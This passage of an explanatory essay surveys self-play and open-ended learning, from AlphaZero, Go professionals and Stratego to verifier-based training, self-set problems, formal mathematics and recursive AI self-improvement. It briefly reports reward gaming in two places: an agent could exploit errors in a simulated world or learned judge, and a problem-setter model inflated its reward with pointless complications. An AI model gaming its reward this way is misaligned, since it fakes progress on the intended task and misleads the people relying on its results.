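Hughes and colleagues use the example of a television to show why both conditions, novelty and learnability, are necessary. If the television shows only random noise, an observer soon learns how the noise is distributed, and after that nothing new appears. If someone keeps switching it to unrelated channels, the surprises continue, but watching the earlier channels doesn't help the observer predict the next one.

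Hughes and colleagues also define a weaker property, since no observer can watch a system forever. A system is finitely open-ended if it meets both conditions up to some time horizon, such as a month of training.

### AlphaZero while it improves, when it stalls and at perfect play

Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo as open-ended for expert players because it won with moves that professionals would rarely have chosen, and its later versions could beat even people who had learned from earlier ones. The same argument applies to AlphaZero while it is improving. The argument is plausible, but it is based on the record of play rather than on measurements of how well anyone predicted the next version.

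A self-play program stops producing novelty when its training stalls. Jones's smaller Hex networks levelled off well short of perfect play, and a network that has levelled off changes only slightly and more or less at random from one version to the next. Once an observer has learned the size of these changes, they offer nothing new, like the noise on the television. There is still much to learn about the game, but it would take a larger network to learn it.

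A program whose versions cycled, as in rock, paper, scissors, would also fail the test. Each version might beat the one before, but the same versions would keep returning, so no later version would be harder to predict than the hardest one in the first cycle.

A program that plays perfectly and stops changing meets neither condition. Every later version is the same, and once the observer can predict them exactly, seeing more of them doesn't improve the predictions. The program might instead keep switching between different ways to play perfectly. An observer interested in traps for weaker players could still find something new, but one who looked only at results against a perfect opponent could not.

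The answer also changes with the observer's skill. Hughes and colleagues imagine an oracle that knows perfect play in Go and predicts only how AlphaZero would score against it. They argue that no version of AlphaZero would be novel to this oracle, so the program would never be open-ended for it. An average club player continues to find the program's moves surprising, but at some point can no longer work out how to use them. Whether AlphaZero is open-ended for people therefore depends on how much they can learn from it.

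### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched AlphaZero's network for chess ideas that human games lack and tried to teach them to four grandmasters. They represented an idea, or concept, as a list of numbers, v, that picks out a pattern in the network's internal activity. To find one, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with a worse line from the same search. They required that

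v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at each step, where z⁺ and z⁻ are the network's activity along the better and worse lines. This makes the pattern at least as strong in the line AlphaZero chose. (They reversed the inequality for plans that avoid something.) Many lists of numbers can meet these conditions, so they chose the one whose entries had the smallest total size, which leaves most entries at or near zero.

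They then discarded concepts that didn't help another AI system learn to play similar positions, and those that added nothing to what they found in human games. In one position that illustrates a remaining concept, White's queen and rooks are ready to attack a weakened king. Most players would capture a pawn and continue the attack. AlphaZero instead withdraws the queen to regroup on the other side of the board, the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

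*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), the preprint of the study, describes the teaching experiment. One grandmaster was rated between 2600 and 2700, and the other three between 2700 and 2800. Each chose moves in a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's analysis of the same puzzles, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

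| Grandmaster | Puzzles in each test | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 12 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 12 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 16 | 38% | 44% |

Together, the grandmasters solved 13 of 52 puzzles before seeing AlphaZero's analysis and 24 of 52 afterward. If the two sets of puzzles were equally hard, a difference this large would occur by chance less than one time in twenty. But the fourth grandmaster's gain was a single puzzle, and no comparison group practised without seeing the analysis, so some of the improvement could come from practice or from easier puzzles in the second test.

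Teaching also failed in some cases. One concept involved gaining space on the board instead of winning back material. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle on this concept before the teaching, but missed the move AlphaZero chose in another puzzle afterwards. In other puzzles, players mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose a different one.

This experiment nearly tests learnability, because the players had to predict AlphaZero's choices after seeing some of its earlier ones. But all the choices came from one finished program, so the results don't show whether people could keep up with a program that was still improving. Because Schut and colleagues also selected concepts that could be taught to another AI system, the experiment can't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people are unable to learn.

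AlphaZero learns some things that human chess players already know. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can be read from the trained network's activity, although it trained without human games. Many of these concepts became detectable at about the same stage of training, when the program's knowledge of openings was also developing quickly.

### Professional Go after 2016

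Go provides evidence from far more players. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021, using only the first 60 moves of each game. KataGo estimated the chance of winning after each professional's move and after the move KataGo preferred. The smaller the difference, the higher the quality of the professional's move.

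The quality of human play hardly changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory in 2016 and the release of strong Go programs in 2017. After these events, players also began to leave known sequences earlier, although new sequences normally start later as the record of past games grows. Shin and colleagues measured this by finding the first move in each game that produced a sequence not in any earlier game in their data.

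Before the strong programs appeared, these novel moves scored 0.61 points lower on the quality index than other moves, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, familiar moves improved by 0.60 points and novel ones by 1.11. Novel moves were still slightly worse on average, but the gap had shrunk to 0.09.

Shin and colleagues also tested whether professionals had simply memorised the programs' moves. About 40 per cent of the human moves matched KataGo's choice, but the moves that didn't match improved too. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, although 99 per cent of games had left known sequences by move 21, so memorised openings can't explain all of the improvement. Copying probably still played a part, since *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes a steep rise since 2017 in how often human moves match those of a program like KataGo.

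The timing alone doesn't prove that the programs caused the improvement, but *Computers and chess masters*, a review of research on AI's effect on elite players, reports that Korean players who had no access to a strong Go program during army service didn't improve significantly, while others who had access did. The way people study the programs may also matter. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) reports that people's decisions seem to improve when they can see an AI system's reasoning.

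Shin and colleagues' study measured the quality of moves in professional games, not results against AlphaGo, but Hughes and colleagues cite it as evidence that people can improve their win rate against the program by learning from it. *Computers and chess masters* reports another study in which people's improvement levelled off at about two percentage points in less than two years. Go programs kept improving for much longer. People clearly learned from the programs, but the definition requires them to keep learning, and these results give little reason to think they did.

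### Beyond exact rules and a visible board

Chess and Go provide an exact simulator, a definite result and an opponent that improves at the learner's pace. They also have a fixed set of moves, which lets the network assign a probability to each one.

Researchers have removed some of these advantages. The 2019 DeepMind program that Silver and Sutton cite planned with rules it had learned from experience. Stratego removes another advantage, because much of the position is hidden. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of different ranks and tries to capture the opponent's flag. Players learn an opposing piece's rank only when it fights one of their own. There are more than 10³³ possible arrangements, compared with 1,326 hands in Texas hold'em poker.

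Hidden information makes self-play harder because a move's value depends on what the opponent expects. A player who attacks only with strong pieces reveals their ranks, so bluffing sometimes helps. But if one side bluffs more often, the other should challenge more often, which makes bluffing less useful. Two copies of a program can therefore cycle through the same strategies instead of improving.

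In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) dealt with this in a program called Ataraxos. They added a training term that pulls the program towards random play, and they limited how much the program can change in one step. Both the pull and the steps start large and shrink over time. When the team weakened the pull too quickly, the program improved rapidly at first, then became too predictable to learn much more.

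Ataraxos can't search from the true position during a game because the opponent's pieces are hidden. A second network estimates which arrangements of those pieces are likely. The program samples from these arrangements, plays each possible move forward, and averages the main network's evaluations of the resulting positions. It then raises the probabilities of the better moves, using the same kind of adjustment as in training. The second network learned from self-play games in which the simulator could reveal the hidden pieces, so the program depended on complete information during training.

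The main training run for Ataraxos produced 163 million games in a week on 16 H100 graphics processors. Training the second network took four days on four of those processors. Sokota and colleagues put the total cost at a few thousand dollars. Root.cz's *AI poráží nejlepšího hráče hry stratego*, a Czech news item based on an Ars Technica report, gives estimates of $8,000 for Ataraxos and $3 million to $4.5 million for DeepNash, DeepMind's earlier Stratego program. DeepNash reached expert level without search, according to *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), but it did not match the best human players.

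Ataraxos then played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, winning 15, drawing four and losing one. Its 85 per cent score implies a lead of about 300 Elo points, though Elo is less reliable in Stratego because good players must choose some moves at random. AtaraxosAI's *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer*, the team's archive of the games, notes that Niemeijer knew the program would not adapt, so he could look for a weakness and keep using it. He didn't find one that worked reliably. But 20 games are a much weaker test than training an adversary against the program, as researchers did with KataGo.

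Sokota and colleagues used the same methods in three other games, including Hanabi, where all players cooperate, and the Chinese card game dou dizhu, where two players team up against a third. This weakens Marcus's prediction that self-play would become less effective as games became less like chess and Go. But he was right that designers would have to add something, since Ataraxos needed a network to estimate hidden information.

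A fixed set of moves can also be much larger than in chess. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program that plays a real-time strategy game with hidden information and a huge number of possible actions. The program learned only from whether it won or lost. After seven days of self-play on four graphics processors, it beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

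These programs still relied on a fast simulator and on rules that determined the result. Sokota and colleagues acknowledge the need for a simulator, describing their method as practical for problems "for which fast, accurate simulators can be constructed".

### Worlds with many tasks

In self-play, the opponent improves along with the learner, which keeps the difficulty suitable. Most tasks have no such opponent, so the difficulty has to be adjusted in another way. DeepMind tried this in XLand, a simulated three-dimensional world introduced in 2021. Its second version, from 2023, could generate 25 billion tasks by varying the landscape and the games an agent had to play there. DeepMind's agent, AdA, trained more often on the tasks it was likely to learn most from.

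AdA also learned to handle tasks it had not seen in training, some immediately and others after a few attempts. Marcus had complained that AlphaZero showed no such transfer from one game to another. Training on varied tasks can produce transfer, at least between tasks in the same simulated world.

Training on varied tasks did not make AdA's learning endless. Hughes and colleagues write that its behaviour became less novel after about a month of training, so they call AdA finitely open-ended. They attribute this to the limited range of tasks and the size of the network. The 2023 experiments support this explanation, because the agent could handle more kinds of task when DeepMind enlarged its network or gave it more tasks to train on. Hughes and colleagues think AdA would almost certainly have stopped being open-ended if it had been given ten times the computation with no other change.

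An earlier system, POET, changed the tasks during training. It paired agents with obstacle courses and made small changes to the courses as the agents improved. It also moved agents between courses, so that a skill learned on one could help on another. Some agents solved courses that agents trained directly on those courses could not. But POET can only produce the kinds of terrain that its designers' settings allow, so its agents too will stop improving once they can solve every course it can produce.

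More recent work tries to remove that limit by having a neural network generate the world. Hughes and colleagues suggest combining models like Genie, which can simulate interactive environments, with learned judges of success to provide a much wider range of tasks. But such a system would lack a board game's exact rules and unambiguous result. An agent could then score well by exploiting mistakes in the simulated world or in the judge, and more training might improve its ability to do that rather than the intended task. Language models can also write new tasks, but someone or something still has to check the answers.

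### Can a game with a fixed goal be open-ended?

A fixed goal doesn't by itself rule out endless novelty, though it is one objection to calling self-play open-ended. AlphaZero tries to win at chess from its first game to its last. Living things have likewise always had to survive and reproduce, and evolution has kept finding new ways for them to do so. Hughes and colleagues cite conditions for open-ended evolution, proposed by Lisa Soros and Kenneth Stanley in 2014, that allow a fixed requirement for reproduction as long as evolution keeps creating new ways to meet it. Once trees existed, for example, animals could live by eating leaves or nesting in branches.

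Self-play does something similar for a while, because each stronger opponent presents new problems. In chess and Go this process has an end, because a program that played perfectly would have no mistakes for a new opponent to expose, whereas animals have no strategy that is safe against every future competitor. The objection is right that a board game can't be open-ended forever, but that is because perfect play exists, not because the goal is fixed.

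Hughes and colleagues' claim that AlphaGo is open-ended within a narrow field is reasonable if it is limited to a time horizon. They give AdA a horizon of about a month but don't give AlphaGo one, although the same reasoning applies. Horizons can vary widely, since Jones's fastest Hex network reached perfect play within hours, while KataGo's public run was still producing stronger networks after more than five years. The horizon may be shorter for human observers, because a program stops being open-ended for them once they can no longer learn from its progress.

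A larger board would delay the point at which improvement stops, as it did in Hex, but a self-play program can't enlarge its own board. It produces its own opponents and training games, while people choose the game.

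## Self-play and self-set tasks in language models and mathematics

Language models first learn from human text, and many then train on their own attempts at problems. A computer checks these attempts, much as the rules of Go determine who won a game.

### Learning with a verifier

A verifier is a procedure that automatically checks whether an answer is correct. It can compare a model's final answer to a mathematics problem with a known one, or run the model's code for a programming task on a set of tests. In the training method that Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, the model writes several answers to a problem, and the verifier gives each a reward of 1 or 0. A training step then makes the correct answers more probable and the incorrect ones less so.

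In common versions of the method, the size of each change depends on how an answer compares with the model's other answers to the same problem. If two answers out of eight are correct, the average reward is 0.25, so each correct answer counts as +0.75 and each incorrect one as −0.25. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing, so a problem is useful only while the model gets some answers right and others wrong.

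The table compares this method with AlphaZero's training.

| Step | AlphaZero | Language model with a verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Random weights | A network trained on human text |
| Source of tasks | Positions from its own games | Usually a fixed set of problems |
| Attempt | A tree search before every move | Several complete answers |
| Check | The rules determine the winner | A program checks the answer |
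| What the network learns to produce | The search's move probabilities and the game's result | More answers like the correct ones |
| Source of harder tasks | An opponent that improves with the program | New problems from people or from a model |

Human text matters because a model that started with random weights would almost never write a correct answer, so training would have few correct answers to reinforce. AlphaZero avoids this problem because one side can win a game even when both play badly.

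### A better target for every move

AlphaZero also gets more information from each attempt. Eric Jang, a robotics researcher who rebuilt AlphaGo with newer tools, discovered how much this matters through a mistake in his own program, which he describes in a May 2026 interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Eric Jang*. His program used tree search to choose moves, but he trained its network only to imitate the winning side's moves. Its score against KataGo rose to about 50 per cent and then stalled.

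Jang illustrates the problem with two equally strong programs that play 100 games, with the winner making about 150 moves in each. Chance decides 99 of the games, and one unusually good move decides the other. Training on the winners' moves gives the network about 15,000 examples, but only one of them would improve its play, and the game results don't show which one.

AlphaZero doesn't need to find that move, because its search gives the network a separate target for every position, whoever wins the game.

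Ordinary training with a verifier is closer to Jang's mistake. A model may write more than 100,000 tokens, or pieces of words, and get one score for the whole answer, so training strengthens irrelevant steps along with useful ones. Jang told the Dwarkesh Podcast that such training can still work with millions of attempts, especially if developers subtract the average result so that ordinary successes count for less.

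Language models could in principle search before each step too, but reasoning lacks Go's limited set of moves and its reliable evaluation of unfinished work. A Go player has at most 361 moves, whereas a line of reasoning can continue in an almost unlimited number of ways. AlphaZero's search also relies on counting how often it has tried each move, and a language model would rarely produce the same continuation twice. AlphaZero's value network can estimate who is winning in the middle of a game, but predicting whether half an argument will lead to a correct answer is much harder. According to the Dwarkesh Podcast, the developers of the language model DeepSeek-R1 tried tree search and could not get it to work.

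Jang doesn't rule out a later version of the idea. He thinks mathematics may suit search better than, say, a business negotiation, because it has a more rigid structure and a solver can go back when a line of reasoning fails.

### New ability or greater reliability

Self-play led Go programs to strategies nobody had taught them. Training with a verifier might likewise lead language models to new reasoning strategies, or it might only make them more reliable at solving problems they could already solve occasionally.

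Yue and colleagues tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

| Model | Chance of solving A | Chance of solving B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 2% | 6% | 96% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model does far better with one attempt. With 128 attempts, the original model almost always solves problem A and usually solves problem B, while the trained model never solves problem B. Training has made the model more reliable but narrowed the range of problems it can solve.

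Yue and colleagues found this pattern in models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. Given 128 attempts at each problem in Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9 per cent more of them before training than after. As training continued, success on the first attempt rose while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell. Six training algorithms gave similar results.

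A model can also guess the right number, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind some of the rarest successes. On the hardest problems that the models solved in one collection of school mathematics, the original model gave at least one valid argument for 24 of 25, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Guessing therefore explains little of the original model's success on these problems. Learning from a stronger model's answers, by contrast, did extend the range of problems a model could solve.

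Mingjie Liu and colleagues at the chip company Nvidia reached the opposite conclusion in *ProRL*, also from 2025. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps, much longer than was usual, on mathematics, programming, science questions and logic puzzles. The trained model solved some problems that the original failed on every attempt, and the gains were largest where the original was weakest. In June 2026, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* also argued that training can go beyond the original model, by using a curriculum, or planned sequence of problems.

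The two results from 2025 may both be right. Yue and colleagues mostly tested mathematics and programming, which language models have already seen a lot of in human text. A model trained for longer on less familiar puzzles has more left to discover. Yue and colleagues also say their results apply to current methods, and suggest longer training and repeated interaction with an environment as ways to do better.

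The disagreement is partly about what counts as "new". Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random typing would produce every correct proof given enough attempts, so they limit their tests to a practical number of attempts. AlphaGo Zero would easily pass such a test, because its untrained network would not beat a professional even in a million games. But AlphaGo Zero started from random play. AlphaGo Master is a closer parallel to a language model because it began with human games, and it still went far beyond them. Starting from human data therefore doesn't by itself explain why a language model would stop at its original abilities.

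Greater reliability can also amount to a new ability on long tasks. If a model gets each of 20 steps right half the time, it completes all 20 about once in a million attempts. At 95 per cent per step, it succeeds in 36 per cent of attempts. The model would only look more reliable on a test of short problems, but someone who needed the whole task done would see a new ability.

### Models that set their own problems

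A fixed set of problems stops being useful once a model has solved the ones it can, so researchers have also trained models to write new problems. Two systems from 2025 did this without human-written training problems, although both started with models trained on human text.

In Absolute Zero, by Andrew Zhao and colleagues, a single model wrote small programming puzzles and solved them, and the computer ran the code to check the answers. A 7-billion-parameter version gained about 10 points on average across tests of mathematics and programming. R-Zero, by Chengsong Huang and colleagues, trained one copy of a model to set problems and another to solve them. After three rounds, a 4-billion-parameter model gained about 6.5 points on mathematics tests.

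R-Zero had no independent verifier and treated the solver's most common answer as correct. As the problems became harder, the share of these answers that were actually correct fell from 79 to 63 per cent. Training on them can reinforce the solver's mistakes. In Go, by contrast, the rules determine the winner correctly however strong the players become.

In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined why systems of this kind stop improving even when they have an exact verifier. They used Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs that a computer can check. One model, the solver, tried to prove 3,323 statements. For each statement it had not yet proved, a second model wrote a related but easier one for the solver to practice on.

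Earlier systems had mostly rewarded the problem-setter based on how often the solver succeeded, to favor problems that were neither trivial nor impossible. Bailey and colleagues found that over a long run, the problem-setter learned to earn this reward by adding useless complications. Eventually, more than 80 per cent of its problems required the solver to prove a statement of the form "A or B", compared with fewer than 10 per cent of the original statements. The conclusions also grew to almost ten times their normal length. Although the solver had more problems to practise on, it made less progress on the ones that mattered.

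To prevent this, Bailey and colleagues added a third model, the guide, which scores each practice problem from 0 to 1 for relevance and clarity. The problem-setter's reward is

reward = (1 − s) × guide's score

where s is the share of the solver's attempts that succeed. If the solver succeeds in two attempts out of eight and the guide gives the problem 0.8, the reward is 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6. Problems that the solver never solves earn nothing, and neither do the easiest 30 per cent.

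The solver can cause a plateau too. Under one common training method, its answers soon became almost identical across attempts, so it solved each problem either every time or never. The problem-setter gets no reward in either case, so it had nothing to learn from. Bailey and colleagues avoided this with a simpler method that trained the solver only on correct proofs of problems it solved at most half the time.

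With these changes, training continued for 200 rounds. A curve fitted to the results suggests that the system would eventually solve 7 per cent more of the statements than one given the best ordinary training with a verifier. Adding the guide raised the estimated limit slightly, from 65.5 to 67.1 per cent, and Bailey and colleagues warn against relying on differences below 1.1 per cent.

The experiment also bears on the dispute about new ability. Ordinary training left 1,346 of the statements unsolved after about 4 million attempts. The system with self-set problems solved almost 10 per cent of these after about 8 million attempts, including those on the practice problems. It had a larger budget, but ordinary training had stopped making progress, and sampling more proofs from the original model also did worse. Easier problems of the right kind apparently helped the solver reach proofs that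 it would otherwise have been very unlikely to find.

Bailey and colleagues also report that their 7-billion-parameter model solved more statements than a related model with 671 billion parameters. The comparison is uneven. The larger model had four attempts at each statement, while the smaller one had about 1,600 over the whole run, trained on those same statements, and was credited with any it solved during the run. The result shows how far a small model can get on a fixed list of problems, but not that it became better at mathematics than the larger model.

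### A generator and a learner that start from nothing

All these systems started from a model trained on human text. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) instead trained two networks from random weights. One network, the generator, writes short computer programs, and the other, the learner, is trained to predict the symbols those programs print.

The programs use a minimal language with eight basic instructions and ten shortcuts. Any string of instructions runs without an error, so the generator can start by writing at random. A six-instruction program can print 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 and so on. In principle, the language can express any computation.

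Cowsik and colleagues first considered rewarding programs whose output was hard to predict. But a program can score well by printing random symbols, and the learner gains nothing from these, just as it gains nothing from the television noise in Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-ended learning. Cowsik and colleagues therefore looked for output that extends what the learner has already learned.

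Let g be the direction in which a program's output would change the learner's weights, and Δ the change in those weights since the halfway point of training so far. The reward is roughly

|g · Δ|

after an adjustment for how fast each weight has been changing. Output that the learner has mastered makes g close to zero. Random output pushes the weights in directions unrelated to earlier progress, so it earns little as well. Cowsik and colleagues chose this reward after trying several others on a small scale, so the result depended on human experiments even though the networks saw no human examples.

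They then tested the learner on text, images, speech, melodies, DNA and mathematical sequences, none of which it had trained on. As training compute C increased, its prediction error followed

L(C) = E + A · C^(−α)

where E is the level at which the error would settle, and A and α describe how quickly it approaches that level. Choosing programs at random from the same language improved the learner much more slowly, so the adaptive generator made a real difference. It also began producing the Fibonacci sequence by round 512, whereas random choice would have needed more than 53,000 rounds on average.

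A generator designed by people can still do better than self-play in its own field. Training on artificial grammars led to better predictions of text and computer code, while the self-play system did better on images, music and speech. Given a few examples, the self-play system's learner could also carry out simple new tasks, such as reversing a string of symbols, without further training.

The researchers trained the networks without natural data, but they used the learner's results on text and DNA to choose settings such as the learning rate. The models had fewer than 25 million parameters, and Yoav Levine, who supervised the study, called it a proof of concept in Science X's *AI learns to predict the world without ever seeing it*.

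The equation also shows a limit, since E is higher for this learner than for one trained on natural data. The learner cannot find out which words English uses or which city is the capital of France by writing programs, however many it writes. Cowsik and colleagues call such facts "contingent information" and say that a system can get them only from the world. A Go program doesn't need such information, because the rules of Go alone determine the best move.

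### Formal mathematics

Formal mathematics comes closest to a board game. The statement to prove serves as the starting position, each proof step as a move, and a finished proof as a win. The proof checker Lean rejects any step that breaks the rules.

DeepMind's AlphaProof adapts AlphaZero's network and tree search to the proof assistant Lean. Lean shows what remains to be proved after every step, which partly provides a way to evaluate unfinished work that ordinary reasoning in text lacks. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems. Together with a separate geometry program, it earned a silver-medal score, but it needed up to three days for a problem, and people had to translate the problems into Lean first.

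Mathematics has no opponent to make the next problem harder. For the hardest Olympiad problems, AlphaProof therefore trained on many variations of the target problem, written by a language model that did not learn during the process. Bailey and colleagues found that a similarly fixed problem-setter worked better than training without practice problems, but the solver soon mastered most of the problems the setter could produce. A problem-setter that kept learning did better than the fixed one.

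Lean also checks a proof only against the formal statement, which may differ from what its author meant. Bailey and colleagues began with 5,000 problems that a program had translated into Lean, then used another AI model to remove those that translation errors had made unprovable. They kept 3,323, so about a third of the translations appeared to be faulty. A translation error can also make a hard problem easy, and Lean will accept a correct proof of the easier version.

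The same limit applies to the 722 mathematics manuscripts that OpenAI published in October 2026 in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. An unreleased model wrote them, and many come with proofs in Lean. They include a claimed result on the Riemann zeta function, which is central to the study of prime numbers, and a claimed proof of one case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. OpenAI warns that the results without formal proofs could contain errors, so mathematicians have to check the arguments for those. For the others, they mainly have to check that the definitions and the theorem in Lean match the claim in the manuscript, which is usually much less work.

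Lean also can't check whether a theorem is new or worth proving. A program could keep proving true but trivial statements, just as the problem-setter in Bailey and colleagues' experiment kept producing pointless complications. Mathematicians choose problems partly for what a solution would explain or make possible. The manuscripts are evidence of what a model can now prove, but they don't show that self-play produced the ability.

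Mathematics leaves more room for improvement than chess or Go because there are always more theorems to prove, whereas a game program can get no better than perfect play. A system that learned to choose good problems could keep improving for longer than any Go program, but someone would need to find a way to reward good choices.

### AI systems that help to build AI

The most ambitious version of the analogy applies it to AI research. A better Go network makes the search stronger, and the stronger search produces better training data for the next network. Similarly, a better AI system might help researchers build its successor, which would then help them even more.

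*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes when a self-improvement loop would keep accelerating by itself. It defines algorithmic efficiency by how much training compute a developer needs to reach a given level of ability. By one measure, the compute needed to match the language model GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or a factor of about 2.5 per year.

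Their condition uses elasticities, which give the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 per cent. Progress accelerates without extra people or compute if

a + b × c > 1

Here, *a* measures how past progress affects the rate of new discoveries. It is usually below 1 because good ideas become harder to find. The elasticity *c* measures how much the abilities of AI systems improve when algorithms get better, and *b* measures how much those abilities speed up the search for better algorithms.

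As an invented example, suppose a is 0.4, b is 0.8 and c is 0.5. The total is 0.8, so progress continues but its growth rate falls. If AI systems became twice as useful for research, b would rise to 1.6 and the total to 1.2, so progress would speed up. A loop can therefore help a lot and still fade without more people or computers.

Cunningham and colleagues then make a rough estimate using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI systems into one score. For the acceleration to sustain itself, each additional point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They estimate that the actual figure has been about 9 per cent since coding agents appeared. They conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining but seems to be getting stronger.

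The estimate is uncertain. In a July 2026 note for METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, two of the researchers called their paper's calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration (METR, 2026). The gap between 9 and 15 per cent is therefore weak evidence about the next few years, though it does count against the claim that such an acceleration has already begun.

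*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulates an economy in which AI does all software research and 5 per cent of the work in other fields. Growth in the simulation becomes infinite within six years. That is impossible in a real economy, so the result means only that growth would become extremely fast before something outside the model stopped it. The simulation assumes that AI has already taken over software research, whereas Cunningham and colleagues study how strong the loop is now.

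*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that fast progress alone does not show that a loop is sustaining itself, because the progress may have other causes. A loop could also become self-sustaining before anyone sees progress accelerate. Researchers would therefore have to measure the loop's parts, such as how much each improvement helps with the next one and how long a new system takes to develop.

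*RSI Is the New AGI* reports Anthropic's statement that its model Claude writes 80 per cent of the company's code, up from less than 5 per cent before the first release of its coding tool. The figure is self-reported and measures code rather than discoveries. If programming was only part of what slowed research down, automating most of it would speed up research by much less than it speeds up programming.

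Jang saw this difference when he had AI agents run research on his own Go project. They were good at writing and running experiments and tuning settings, but poor at choosing the next question and getting out of dead ends. Experiments also take computing power and time. An AlphaZero training game took seconds, whereas testing an idea for a large language model may require a long and expensive training run.

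AlphaZero's loop was narrower than the one these economists describe. Self-play improved the network, but people wrote the training algorithm, which stayed the same throughout. People also designed KataGo's later networks. The game programs show that a fixed method with exact feedback can produce a long series of improvements, but they provide little evidence about whether a system could keep finding better methods.

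Some goals in AI research have exact feedback. For example, a program can measure whether a new algorithm trains a network faster, so agents can try thousands of variations. Cunningham and colleagues warn that AI systems might therefore become much better at this kind of optimisation without improving as much at the broader tasks that matter to the economy.
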